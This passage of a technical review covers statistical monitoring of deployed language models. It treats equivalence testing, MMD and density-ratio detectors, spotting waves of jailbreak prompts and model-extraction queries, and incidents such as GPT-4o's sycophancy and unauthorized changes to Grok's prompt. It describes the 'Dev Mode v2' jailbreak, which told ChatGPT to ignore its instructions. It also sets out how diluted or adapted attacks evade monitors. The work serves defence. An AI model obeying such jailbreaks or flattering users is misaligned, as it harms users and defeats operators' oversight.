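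| 90% confidence interval for the change | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 points | A real change, but an acceptable one |
| 3 to 9 points | A change that is too large |
| −1 to 5 points | Not enough data |

An ordinary test would flag the first two cases alike. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in Korean and English, has examples of the first. Four models did significantly better in one language than the other, but by at most 4.8 points, within the chosen margin of 10. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses the stricter kind of rule in the second row. It counts a fine-tuned model as having a hidden behavior only if the lower end of a 95% interval is more than 20 points above an unmodified model's rate. The model must also show the behavior on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. Seven of 13 models met both conditions.

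Showing that a change is acceptably small can take a lot of data. If two versions disagree on a share p_d of the test questions and the true difference in accuracy is zero, the number of questions needed for 80% power at a margin m is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\,p_d}{m^2}.$$

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* compares two compressed copies of one model whose accuracy on math questions differed by 0.58 points. Exactly one copy was right on 17.7% of questions, and each copy was right on about half of those. The paper calculates that it would take 2,730 questions to show that the copies' accuracies are within 2 points of each other. But that many questions gives only about 60% power, because the calculation uses a normal quantile of 0.842 instead of the 1.282 needed to rule out a 2-point difference in both directions. Reaching 80% power would take about 3,780 questions.

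Opposite changes can cancel out in a behavior score, as they can in an embedding. If toxicity rises in answers about one ethnic group and falls by the same amount in answers about another, Richter and colleagues' test may miss the shift unless it is run separately for each group.

### Choosing the tolerance

One way to set a tolerance is to measure variation that users already accept. Acharyya and colleagues do this with a set of prompts that mean the same thing. For yes-or-no answers, they compare the new rate p̂ with the rate p̂_j for each of m such prompts, and report a difference only if the smallest gap is large:

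$$T=\min_{j\le m}\left|\hat p_j-\hat p\right|>\varepsilon.$$

Suppose three accepted versions of a question produce "Yes" 87%, 91% and 95% of the time. A new rate of 93% is 2 points from the nearest accepted rate, while 70% is 17 points away. The method was designed to compare prompts, but an operator could use it to check an updated model by collecting the accepted rates from the old one. Adding prompts to the set makes real changes harder to detect, since one of the estimated rates may be close to the new rate by chance.

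Another way to set a tolerance is to ask what size of change would affect a decision. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) treats differences of up to 5 points among the best models as negligible because the next group was 30 to 48 points behind. This is easier to defend than a tolerance based on sampling settings, because changing those settings may change a model's toxicity more than users would accept.

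A neural net distance is harder to interpret than percentage points. Richter and colleagues found that their estimates of the distance for two of the corrupted checkpoints kept growing as they added training data, up to the full set of prompts. A tolerance estimated from 100,000 prompts may therefore be too lenient for a test that uses 2,000. They suggest estimating the tolerance with the same batch size and number of samples as the test.

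If people disagree about the right margin, an auditor can report the smallest one that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) takes this approach because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect would be statistically significant. For a refusal rate that rose by 0.8 points with a standard error of 0.4, the smallest margin at the 5% level is 0.8 + 1.645 × 0.4, or about 1.5 points. The data therefore show that the rise is small enough for a customer who can accept 2 points, but they don't show this for one who can accept only 1.

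Rare but severe behavior needs a separate rule, because the neural net distance is always smaller than the share of answers that changed. A new behavior that affects one answer in 1,000 therefore stays within even the strictest tolerance in the toxicity experiment, 0.0038, however dangerous those answers are. As with density-ratio scores, the operator should count such behavior directly, and here can set the allowed increase to zero.

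## Can a monitor see a wave of jailbreak attempts in incoming prompts?

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model break its rules. "Dev Mode v2", a jailbreak template that spread in 2023, told ChatGPT to ignore its earlier instructions and act as if "Developer Mode" were enabled. It ended with a blank for any harmful request. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) used archived votes from JailbreakChat, a site where people shared and rated such templates, to simulate which ones people would have used on each day of 2023. Different templates dominated at different times. When a template goes viral, many people send nearly the same text within days, and an operator might hope to notice this in the traffic even if no filter recognizes the template.

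### How ordinary traffic dilutes an attack

Let p′ be the density of reference prompts and q the density of attack prompts. If attacks make up a share ε of current traffic and the rest has not changed, the current density is

$$p=(1-\varepsilon)\,p'+\varepsilon q,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p-p'=\varepsilon\,(q-p').$$

As with a provider that sends only some requests to a substitute model, the squared MMD shrinks with the square of the share:

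$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(p,p')=\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{MMD}^2(q,p').$$

A 1% wave therefore produces one ten-thousandth of the squared MMD that pure attack traffic would.

The plain Pearson divergence also shrinks like ε² if the reference traffic already contains some prompts like the attacks. In that case r − 1 = ε(q/p′ − 1), and

$$\mathrm{PE}=\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\chi^2(q\,\|\,p'),$$

where χ² is again twice the plain Pearson divergence. It can be very large. Suppose a monitor sorts prompts into two categories, those that ask the model to play an AI without rules and all others, and every attack falls into the first. If 0.1% of reference prompts were of this kind, χ² is 1/0.001 − 1 = 999, and a 1% wave gives a divergence of 0.05. If a role-play app had already made them 10% of traffic, χ² is 9 and the same wave gives only 0.00045.

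If the attacks are entirely new, so that p′ is zero wherever q is not, the plain divergence is infinite. The relative density ratio is then at its cap of 1/α for attack prompts and equals (1−ε)/(1−αε) for all others. Adding the two contributions gives

$$\mathrm{PE}_\alpha=\tfrac12\alpha\varepsilon\Big(\frac1\alpha-1\Big)^2+\tfrac12(1-\alpha\varepsilon)\Big(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\alpha\varepsilon}-1\Big)^2=\frac{\varepsilon(1-\alpha)^2}{2\alpha(1-\alpha\varepsilon)}.$$

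For small waves this is proportional to ε rather than ε².

| Attack share | Squared MMD, relative to pure attack traffic | Relative divergence, α = 0.1, new kind of prompt | Chance that 50 prompts contain no attack | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.004 | 95% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.04 | 61% | 299 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 8% | 59 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.5% | 29 |

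The last two columns apply to every method. The sliding-window RuLSIF detector described earlier used windows of 50 vectors. If each vector represented one prompt and jailbreak attempts made up 1% of prompts, about 60% of windows would contain no attempts.

The relative divergence figures also assume that the exact ratio is known, and a fitted ratio can miss the wave entirely. Suppose RuLSIF has just two kernels, one for attack prompts and one for all others. The fitted height for attacks is then ε/(αε + λ), where λ is the penalty. For a 1% wave at α = 0.1, the true ratio is 10. With λ = 0.001, the fitted height is 5 and the score falls from 0.041 to 0.028. With λ = 0.01, the height is 0.91, below the 0.98 for ordinary prompts, and the score is slightly below zero. The height exceeds 1 only if λ is less than (1−α)ε, so an operator looking for a 1% wave needs to include penalties well below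 0.01 in the cross-validation.

### Finding the prompts behind an alarm

An alarm about 10,000 prompts isn't much use unless someone can find the hundred that caused it. The fitted ratio helps because it gives each prompt its own score. With the reference density on top, the ratio is

$$w(x)=\frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}=\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon+\varepsilon\,q(x)/p'(x)}.$$

It is slightly above 1 for ordinary prompts and close to 0 for prompts that are far more common in the attack. It also gives the probability that a prompt belongs to the wave:

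$$\Pr(\text{attack}\mid x)=\frac{\varepsilon q(x)}{p(x)}=1-(1-\varepsilon)\,w(x).$$

In the two-category example, prompts about an AI without rules rise from 0.1% to 1.1% of traffic. Their ratio w is 0.09, so 91% of these prompts come from the wave. An analyst would sort the current prompts by w and read those with the lowest values first. Statisticians call this approach inlier-based outlier detection because the reference sample contains only normal items, or inliers.

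Yamada and colleagues tested whether a density ratio could be used to pick out off-topic posts from online newsgroups. They represented each post by how often each of 100 words appeared in it. The reference sample was 200 posts about computers, and the current sample was 200 more posts about computers plus 10 on another subject.

| Subject of the 10 posts | RuLSIF, α = 0 | RuLSIF, α = 0.95 | One-class support vector machine |
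|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Recreation | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Talk | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

The figures are ROC AUCs. The support vector machine learns a boundary around the reference data without using the density of the current data. The high α did best here, although it had performed poorly in many of the two-sample tests. Yamada and colleagues explain that a smoother ratio is easier to estimate when the data have many coordinates. A small α tended to work better on data with few coordinates.

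An AUC of 0.82 could be good enough for an investigation, though not for blocking prompts. Suppose the scores of ordinary and attack prompts follow bell curves of equal width, and 100 of 10,000 prompts are attacks. The 100 most suspicious prompts would then include about 14 attacks, compared with about 1 in a random sample of 100. At an AUC of 0.70, they would include about 6. If the attacks share a template, someone reading the 100 prompts would probably notice.

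It can be harder to see why a prompt got a low ratio. *Interpreting Outliers* (2017) addresses this by fitting a locally linear ratio and selecting features at the same time, so an analyst can see which features made an item stand out. This helps most when individual features are meaningful, as word counts are. It helps less with text embeddings, whose coordinates usually have no clear meaning on their own.

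A simpler novelty score uses only the reference data. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes how the security company Sangfor embeds each conversation and computes its average distance from the 10 nearest examples in its filter's training data, to find harmful topics that nobody has yet named. A single odd prompt can score as high as one of a thousand copies, whereas a density ratio also accounts for how common such prompts are now. The paper calls automatic detection unreliable for new jailbreak techniques, as opposed to new topics, because the techniques vary so much.

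### What happens on diluted traffic

No published study appears to have tested a density-ratio monitor on a wave of jailbreaks. *Blink of an eye* (2025) detects jailbreaks with a likelihood ratio, but that ratio compares how probable one text is under two models, one with safety training and one without, rather than comparing two periods of traffic.

The closest evidence is about a different attack, model extraction, in which someone sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the answers. In October 2026, The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* reported that OpenAI had disrupted one such campaign involving more than 15,000 accounts. With queries spread over that many accounts, each account may look ordinary, which is a good reason to test traffic pooled across accounts.

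Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, did this with MMD:

1. They embedded past harmless queries and set aside 80% of them as a reference pool.
2. They computed the squared MMD between many pairs of batches from this pool and used the 95th percentile as the alarm threshold.
3. They computed the squared MMD between each new window of 1,500 queries and 20 reference batches, and averaged the results.
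4. They raised an alarm if the average exceeded the threshold.

They tested 14 pairings of attack queries with normal queries and varied the share of attack queries in the window.

| Attack share | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The false alarm rate is far below the 5% expected from a 95th percentile threshold, probably because an average over 20 batches varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. This leaves room to lower the threshold and detect more attacks. On five of the pairings, lowering it to the 90th percentile raised detection at a 5% share from 74.4% to 83.6%, with false alarms in 1.6% of harmless windows. The best competing method at a 5% share was a Mahalanobis score, which measures how far queries lie from normal ones relative to the normal spread. It detected 70.5% of the attacks but also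 flagged 14.2% of harmless windows, so the two detection rates aren't directly comparable.

Detection depended heavily on window size. On the same five pairings, with windows of 100 queries, the monitor detected a jailbreak share of 5% only 1.2% of the time and a share of 10% only 4.8% of the time.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues also provides a good check of the ε² rule. They added attack queries to the reference pool, as would happen if an attack had begun before anyone noticed. If attacks make up a share κ of the reference pool, the squared MMD should be proportional to (ε − κ)², so it should depend only on the gap between the two attack shares.

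| Attack share in the reference pool | Attack share in the window | Gap | Windows flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0 points | 0.3% |
| 10% | 10% | 0 points | 0.0% |
| 1% | 5% | 4 points | 31.0% |
| 0% | 5% | 5 points | 59.7% |
| 5% | 0% | 5 points | 62.7% |
| 5% | 10% | 5 points | 57.4% |
| 10% | 5% | 5 points | 62.6% |
| 0% | 10% | 10 points | 90.0% |
| 10% | 0% | 10 points | 93.9% |

The four rows with a gap of 5 points agree closely, as the formula predicts. The table also shows that updating the reference sample during an undetected attack risks making the attack undetectable and causing harmless traffic to set off the alarm.

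Liu and colleagues didn't test shares below 5%. If the ε² rule still holds, a 1% share needs windows 25 times as large, or about 37,500 queries, for the same 59% detection rate. A service with a million prompts a day receives that many in 54 minutes, but an app with 1,000 a day would need more than five weeks.

These results may not carry over to jailbreaks. Much of the normal traffic came from narrow sources, such as movie reviews and news articles. Real chats are more varied, which would make an attack harder to detect. But copies of one viral template resemble each other far more than extraction queries drawn from Wikipedia do, which would make a wave easier to detect. If people copy a template word for word, counting long strings that suddenly recur would probably work better than any test on embeddings. In 10,000 prompts, a 1% wave would include about 100 copies of a text that nobody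 had sent before.

Attackers can also adapt. On one task, Liu and colleagues chose extraction queries that looked more like normal traffic, and detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70%, but the stolen copy's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%. Rewording a jailbreak template might not reduce its effectiveness as much, and a jailbreaker may need only one success, whereas extraction takes many queries.

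### Checking each prompt separately

A classifier that scores each prompt on its own can block the first attack before the model answers, however small a share of the prompts are attacks. It needs examples of similar attacks to do this.

Piet and colleagues measured how quickly those examples go out of date. They collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023 and trained a classifier on the first month. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. They then retrained it every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels. This version did as well as one retrained with human labels, catching 99.7% of jailbreaks and flagging 0.1% of harmless prompts. They attribute this result to the templates changing slowly.

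A completely new technique is a harder test. Piet and colleagues tried their retrained classifier on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attacks that were absent from their data and that search for text that makes a model comply. It caught 14% of the GCG prompts that produced harmful answers and 10% of the AutoDAN ones. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) similarly leaves one type of jailbreak out of the training data and then tests classifiers on it. An ordinary random split puts every type in both the training and test sets, so it can't show how a classifier will handle a new technique.

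A classifier that misses most attempts at a new jailbreak can still help reveal a wave of them, because the operator can monitor how often it flags prompts. Suppose it flags 1% of harmless prompts, and the operator knows that rate exactly. If 1% of prompts are familiar jailbreaks and the classifier catches nearly all of them, the flag rate rises to about 2%, and the operator needs about 800 prompts to detect the rise with 80% power. If the classifier catches only 12% of the attacks, the flag rate rises to 1.11%, and the operator needs about 52,000 prompts. That is the same order of magnitude as the estimate for MMD, although the two calculations assume different false alarm rates and different attacks. A traffic test therefore adds the most when the classifier catches almost none of the attacks.

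Piet and colleagues also tried a method, active monitoring, that looks at what a prompt does instead of what it resembles:

1. It selects prompts that have received a harmful answer, according to a moderation filter.
2. A language model separates the harmful request from the text around it.
3. The program puts ten other harmful requests into that text and sends the results to a small model.
4. It reports a jailbreak if the answers cover at least five different kinds of harm.

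This method caught 79% of the successful GCG prompts and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts, and flagged about 1% of harmless prompts. It did worse than the retrained classifier on the familiar jailbreaks. A monitor could combine the methods by running the third and fourth steps on the prompts with the lowest density ratios, to check whether a suspicious new cluster of prompts can jailbreak the model.

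*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) describes the closest thing to a change detector built for jailbreaks. The method uses the protected model's internal representation of each prompt to compute a conformal p-value for each known source of attacks. This is roughly the share of stored examples from that source that are at least as atypical as the new prompt. The method then combines the p-values across sources and over a recent window of prompts. It is meant to raise an alarm when the stream switches to an unknown source, but not when it switches between known sources, which an existing filter can already handle. But it models a stream that switches from one source to another, which is a different problem from finding a 1% share of attacks in ordinary traffic. It also needs access to the model's internals.

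### Harmless surges

The mixture formula assumes that ordinary traffic stays the same, but in practice it changes. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared samples of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with OpenAI models. It used MAUVE, a similarity score based on text embeddings that is close to 1 when two sets of text have the same distribution.

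| What they compared | Average MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 |
| Different groups of users | 0.61 |
| Earlier and later months | 0.54 |
| Different places | 0.05 |

User groups differed in how early people had started using the service and how many prompts they sent. Language may partly explain the very low figure for places, since Seegmiller and Preum meant to use only English prompts, but one of their examples from Paris is in French.

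A product launch can easily hide a wave of jailbreak attempts. Suppose a launch in France brings in new users who send 5% of all prompts, while jailbreak attempts make up 1%. If both groups of prompts are equally far from the old traffic, the launch alone produces 25 times as much squared MMD as the wave alone. The test will raise an alarm, but the alarm is almost no evidence of jailbreaks. The density ratio doesn't separate the two groups either. If neither kind of prompt existed before, both have a ratio w of 0, so they share the top of the analyst's list, and five out of six prompts there are harmless.

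Repetition isn't a reliable sign of an attack. Seegmiller and Preum read a sample of the prompts and found that people who sent many prompts often reused templates, such as one asking for a short reply to a message with no introduction. When a company connects a new application to a model, thousands of nearly identical prompts can appear overnight, much as they do when a jailbreak goes viral.

An operator can avoid some false alarms from harmless surges by comparing traffic within groups, for example French prompts with earlier French prompts, or one customer's traffic with that customer's past traffic. This also reduces dilution, because a wave that makes up 1% of all traffic may make up 20% of one application's traffic. But each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm, and a new group has little history to compare with. *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation* (2021)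 describes a method that may help with the lack of history. The method learns from related datasets how to estimate the relative density ratio from only a few normal examples. The paper tested outlier detection on datasets in which 5% to 15% of items were outliers, and none of those datasets involved prompts.

For the surges that remain, the model's answers are often more informative than the prompts. The operator can cluster the prompts with the lowest ratios, read a few from each cluster, and check how often the model refused and how often a filter judged its answer harmful. A cluster of recipe questions from new French users should have about the usual rates of both. In a cluster of jailbreaks, at least one rate should be much higher: refusals if the attack is failing, or harmful answers if it is working.

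## What do production systems use, and what have they missed?

Most production monitors use simpler statistics than MMD or a fitted density ratio, and many check one variable at a time. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 publications on monitoring, of which 100 were academic and 36 were "gray" literature, such as blogs, white papers and company websites. The table counts the publications that list each measure for detecting drift in a model's inputs.

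| Measure | Academic | Gray | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 11 | 8 | 19 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Stability index (PSI) | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Wasserstein (earth mover's) distance | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Energy distance | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MMD | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The review's tables list no fitted density ratio, such as RuLSIF. A few of the methods that the review labels "custom" or "machine learning" could use one, but the practice is probably rare. Simple density ratios are common. Nineteen of the publications list the Kullback–Leibler divergence, PSI or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can all be computed from the ratio between two histograms.

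Industry sources may favor these indices because significance tests become too sensitive on large samples. With a million requests in each sample, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flags a gap of 0.002 between the two samples' cumulative distributions, which hardly any user would notice. A fixed threshold on a distance avoids this problem, but somebody has to choose it.

### What the tools do

A 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues covered 94 sources on systems in production and listed 60 tools. Amazon's cloud service SageMaker Model Monitor runs statistical tests and measures distances between distributions. The open-source library Evidently also measures distances and can compare embeddings. Tools for language models rely more on a second language model to grade the answers and on fixed limits for ordinary metrics.

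Few of these tools come with good evidence that they work. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only 9 report tests on a live system. Vendors often cite the scale of use instead. Superwise, for example, says it has monitored more than 10 billion model outputs, but that figure doesn't show how many problems the tool found or missed.

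The tools also leave parts of a system unmonitored. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the answers. No source covers monitoring for all five layers, and only eight cover four of them. Only two sources cover monitoring for changes in the relationship between inputs and correct outcomes.

### A change that the inputs don't show

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, show how a monitor can miss such a change. They used a survey about mental health in technology companies to train a classifier that predicts, from 22 answers, whether a person had sought treatment. They then simulated new respondents. One of the answers was how much a person's mental health interfered with work, and over 20 steps they halved its influence on whether that person sought treatment. The distribution of every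 input stayed the same.

The classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 78% to 69%. For the answer whose influence had changed, the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeded 0.013, far below the alarm threshold of 0.1, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value never fell below 0.24. A monitor that checked all the inputs together using principal components also raised no alarm.

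The monitors did raise alarms, but these did not help find the real change. At least one of the 22 inputs exceeded the Jensen–Shannon threshold in 14 of 21 comparisons, starting before precision had fallen. Lafrance and colleagues attribute this to sampling noise. A small mismatch in the simulation is another possible cause, since the test on age gave a p-value below 0.05 in seven comparisons, when chance would produce about one.

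Tests on single variables fail here. Suppose, for example, that half of all respondents report interference and half seek treatment, both before and after the change.

| Group | Reference share | Current share | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference, treatment | 40% | 32.5% | 0.81 |
| Interference, no treatment | 10% | 17.5% | 1.75 |
| No interference, treatment | 10% | 17.5% | 1.75 |
| No interference, no treatment | 40% | 32.5% | 0.81 |

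Each variable is still split 50–50, so a test on either one alone detects no change. A test on the pairs could compare how often the two answers agree, which falls from 80% to 65%. About 140 people per sample would give 80% power to detect this drop, but the test requires data on who sought treatment. Even a perfectly estimated density ratio over the 22 inputs alone would equal 1 everywhere.

Outcomes often arrive late. Lafrance and colleagues simulated a system that handled 300 cases a day and raised an alarm when precision fell by more than five percentage points. The alarm came after about 10 days when outcomes were immediate and after about 17 when they were a week late. When outcomes were a month late, the alarm hadn't come by the time the simulation ended on day 33.

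A hosted language model could have a similar problem without any change in what counts as correct. If a bug sent users each other's answers, the prompts as a group would look normal, and so would the answers. Only a test that examines each answer together with its prompt, as Model Equality Testing does, could detect the bug.

### Incidents at AI companies

AI companies have described several changes that their checks missed or caught late. The last column of this table is inferred from how the checks work, and the companies did not test it.

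| Change | How long it lasted | How it came to light | Check that could have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests went to the wrong servers, 2025 | 30 days until the first fix | User complaints | Compare server type with prompt length in the logs |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers, 2025 | 8 days | Investigation of complaints | Count unexpected alphabets |
| GPT-4o became sycophantic, 2025 | About 4 days | User feedback and usage data after launch | Score sycophancy before launch |
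| Unauthorized change to Grok's prompt, May 2025 | A few hours | Odd public replies | Compare the full prompt with the approved text |
| Old instructions returned to Grok, July 2025 | 16 hours | Undesired replies | Compare the full prompt with the approved text |
| Claude Code lost its earlier reasoning, 2026 | 15 days | User complaints | Run a test session with a long pause |
| ChatGPT mentioned goblins more often, 2025–2026 | At least 4 months | A researcher's request for word counts | Compare word counts between versions |

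### Faults in a small share of requests

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first of three overlapping faults began on August 5, 2025, when some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for very long prompts. The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first. A routine change in how the company distributed traffic on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. A conversation that reached a wrong server tended to stay there, so some users had repeated problems while others had none.

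A general test on answers would have been unlikely to catch the routing error early on without a very large sample. By the dilution rule for MMD, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests takes about 15,600 times as much data to detect as one that affects every request. If 250 requests were enough to detect a fault affecting every request, the test would need about 3.9 million at 0.8% but only about 9,800 at 16%. Logging each prompt's length and the type of server that answered it could have exposed the error with far less data.

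The second fault, from August 25, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word. Operators should count this kind of rare, new behavior directly. If it affected one English answer in 10,000, a million English answers would contain about 100 cases. Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

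The third fault was harder to reproduce. Different parts of the system calculated probabilities at different levels of precision and could rank different tokens as most likely, so the system sometimes dropped the most likely token. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden a deeper fault in the method for finding the most likely tokens. When engineers removed the workaround in August 2025, that method sometimes returned completely wrong results, only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

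A rank-based test could plausibly have caught the third fault, because losing the most likely token shifts answers toward less likely ones. The test would have had to run at many batch sizes, since probes on a lightly loaded server might never trigger the fault.

Anthropic's benchmarks did not detect the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them to that day's traffic change. An alarm that listed every recent change, including routine ones, might have helped them make the connection. Anthropic's status report *Model output quality* (2025) marks the incident as resolved on September 17, six weeks after the first fault began.

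### An update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy.

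OpenAI had changed the model on purpose, so it needed a measure of the harm rather than a two-sample test to detect the change. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small trial suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy score in its deployment process and launched the model anyway.

A sycophancy score could plausibly have stopped the launch. If the share of bad plans that the model endorsed had risen from 20% to 30%, testing about 290 prompts per version would have given an 80% chance of detecting the rise. User ratings were a poor substitute because flattery can raise them.

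OpenAI responded quickly once it recognized the problem. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, and began a full rollback the next day, which took about 24 hours. It has since added sycophancy tests to its deployment process.

### Instructions that nobody approved

xAI's chatbot Grok had at least two prompt failures in 2025 that did not require any change to the model's weights. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes the company's statement that someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects, such as baseball. The replies stopped within a few hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, but xAI took more than a day to explain them.

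xAI had also blamed an unauthorized change for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes. After the May incident, the company published its prompts and, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, promised a safeguard to stop employees from changing them without review.

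In July, a code update added old instructions to Grok's prompt. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot, according to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A review of the published prompt alone might have missed the old instructions because they came from code elsewhere in the system.

The simplest check for both failures compares the complete prompt that reaches the model with the approved text. User messages and dates vary, so the comparison should cover only the fixed parts and flag any text from an unknown source. A separate team should control the check, so a person who can change the prompt can't also change the approved copy.

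An outside user can't see the full prompt but could have detected the May change by asking ordinary questions. If a fifth of replies to unrelated questions mentioned South Africa, a user who asked 14 such questions would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention.

### Changes outside the model

In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model:

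1. On March 4, the company reduced the default reasoning effort from high to medium to shorten delays. It reversed this on April 7.
2. On March 26, a bug began deleting Claude's earlier reasoning after every turn in any session that had once been idle for more than an hour. The company fixed it on April 10.
3. On April 16, a new instruction limited the length of answers. In combination with other prompt changes, it made Claude's coding worse, and the company removed it on April 20.

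The API, which developers use to reach the model directly, was unaffected, so hourly probes of it would have detected nothing, however sensitive they were. The operator has to send some probes through the product that customers use.

Even a probe through Claude Code would have missed the second change unless it included a long pause. A test session could plausibly have caught the bug by having the model make a decision, waiting more than an hour, and asking for the reason several turns later. The bug also prevented the system from reusing stored computation, which Anthropic believes made some users reach their usage limits faster. Monitoring sessions that had been idle for a rise in the rate of failed reuse might have caught the bug with even less effort.

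After the third change, a test on word counts would probably have detected the shorter answers at once, but Anthropic had asked for shorter answers. The change also harmed coding quality, which weeks of internal testing had not revealed. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one of them. If that means a fall from 70% to 67% of tasks solved, detecting it with 80% power takes about 3,800 independent tasks per version.

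### A habit that grew over months

In the slowest of these changes, which looked harmless, OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins more often after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* contrasts this with faults that cause a sudden drop in a test score. After a safety researcher asked for the two words to be included in an analysis of the chatbot's verbal habits, the company found that mentions of "goblin" had risen by 175%, according to Tech Edition's *ChatGPT develops a goblin obsession after OpenAI tweaks personality settings* (2026).

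Comparing the counts of all words between versions could plausibly have found the rise in goblin mentions without anyone suspecting goblins. Suppose one answer in 10,000 originally mentioned a goblin. An analyst who chose that word in advance would need about 90,000 answers per version to detect the rise with 80% power. Testing 50,000 words at once, with a Bonferroni correction, would raise that to about 380,000. A large chatbot service can collect that many answers quickly, but a small company would need longer.

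A simple density ratio also helps locate the cause. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The setting was about 27 times as common among goblin mentions as among all responses. OpenAI found that the training for this setting had accidentally rewarded metaphors about such creatures, and removed the setting in March 2026.

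After users reported that OpenAI's coding agent Codex was getting worse, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) found no single large fault that explained a steady decline. The investigation pointed instead to gradual shifts in behavior and several smaller problems.

### A workable arrangement

No single test would have caught all these changes. An operator can combine cheap checks that run all the time with slower ones that measure harm:

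1. Software continuously compares the full prompt, settings and model version on each server with the approved ones.
2. Every hour, a program sends short probes through each route that customers use. It also runs a few long test sessions each day, with pauses and tool use.
3. After an alarm, and before every planned release, the operator scores several hundred fixed prompts for behaviors such as refusals, sycophancy and task success. It compares the current version with the approved one.
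4. A person reads a sample of the answers, recent complaints and a list of everything that changed before the alarm.
5. That person accepts the change, reverses it or asks for more data, and records why.

Experts should also check a random sample of live answers every week, even without an alarm, because probes can't show that an answer that used to be correct is now wrong. To detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with 80% power, they need about 690 answers per period. A smaller team can combine several weeks of answers.

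An outside customer can follow much the same routine with its own prompts, but it usually can't see the provider's hidden instructions or reverse an update. It can ask for an older version, switch providers, or turn off the affected feature while it investigates.

### Choosing and keeping reference data

*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera et al., 2025) measured how much it helps to compare each group with its own past data, using a model that predicts breast cancer patients' response to treatment. The study added artificial drift to the model's outputs at four simulated sites and ran Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests with different reference samples.

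| Reference sample | Drifted batches detected | Unchanged batches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All sites pooled, for both reference and current data | 55% | 7% |
| One reference from all sites, with each site tested separately | 90% | 35% |
| Each site's own reference | 86% | 14% |
| Shared reference that adapts to each site | 82% | 21% |

Pooling data from all the sites hid nearly half the drift, while comparing each site with a shared reference caused many false alarms. Using a separate reference for each site gave the best balance between missed drift and false alarms. The evidence is limited because the drift was artificial and two of the sites had only 11 and 14 reference cases.

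The adaptive method updates its reference only when the test finds no drift. This helps keep bad data out, but data with drift too small to trigger the test can still enter the reference. The published rule also requires the p-value to be lower than the last recorded one, which seems backward because a lower p-value is stronger evidence of drift.

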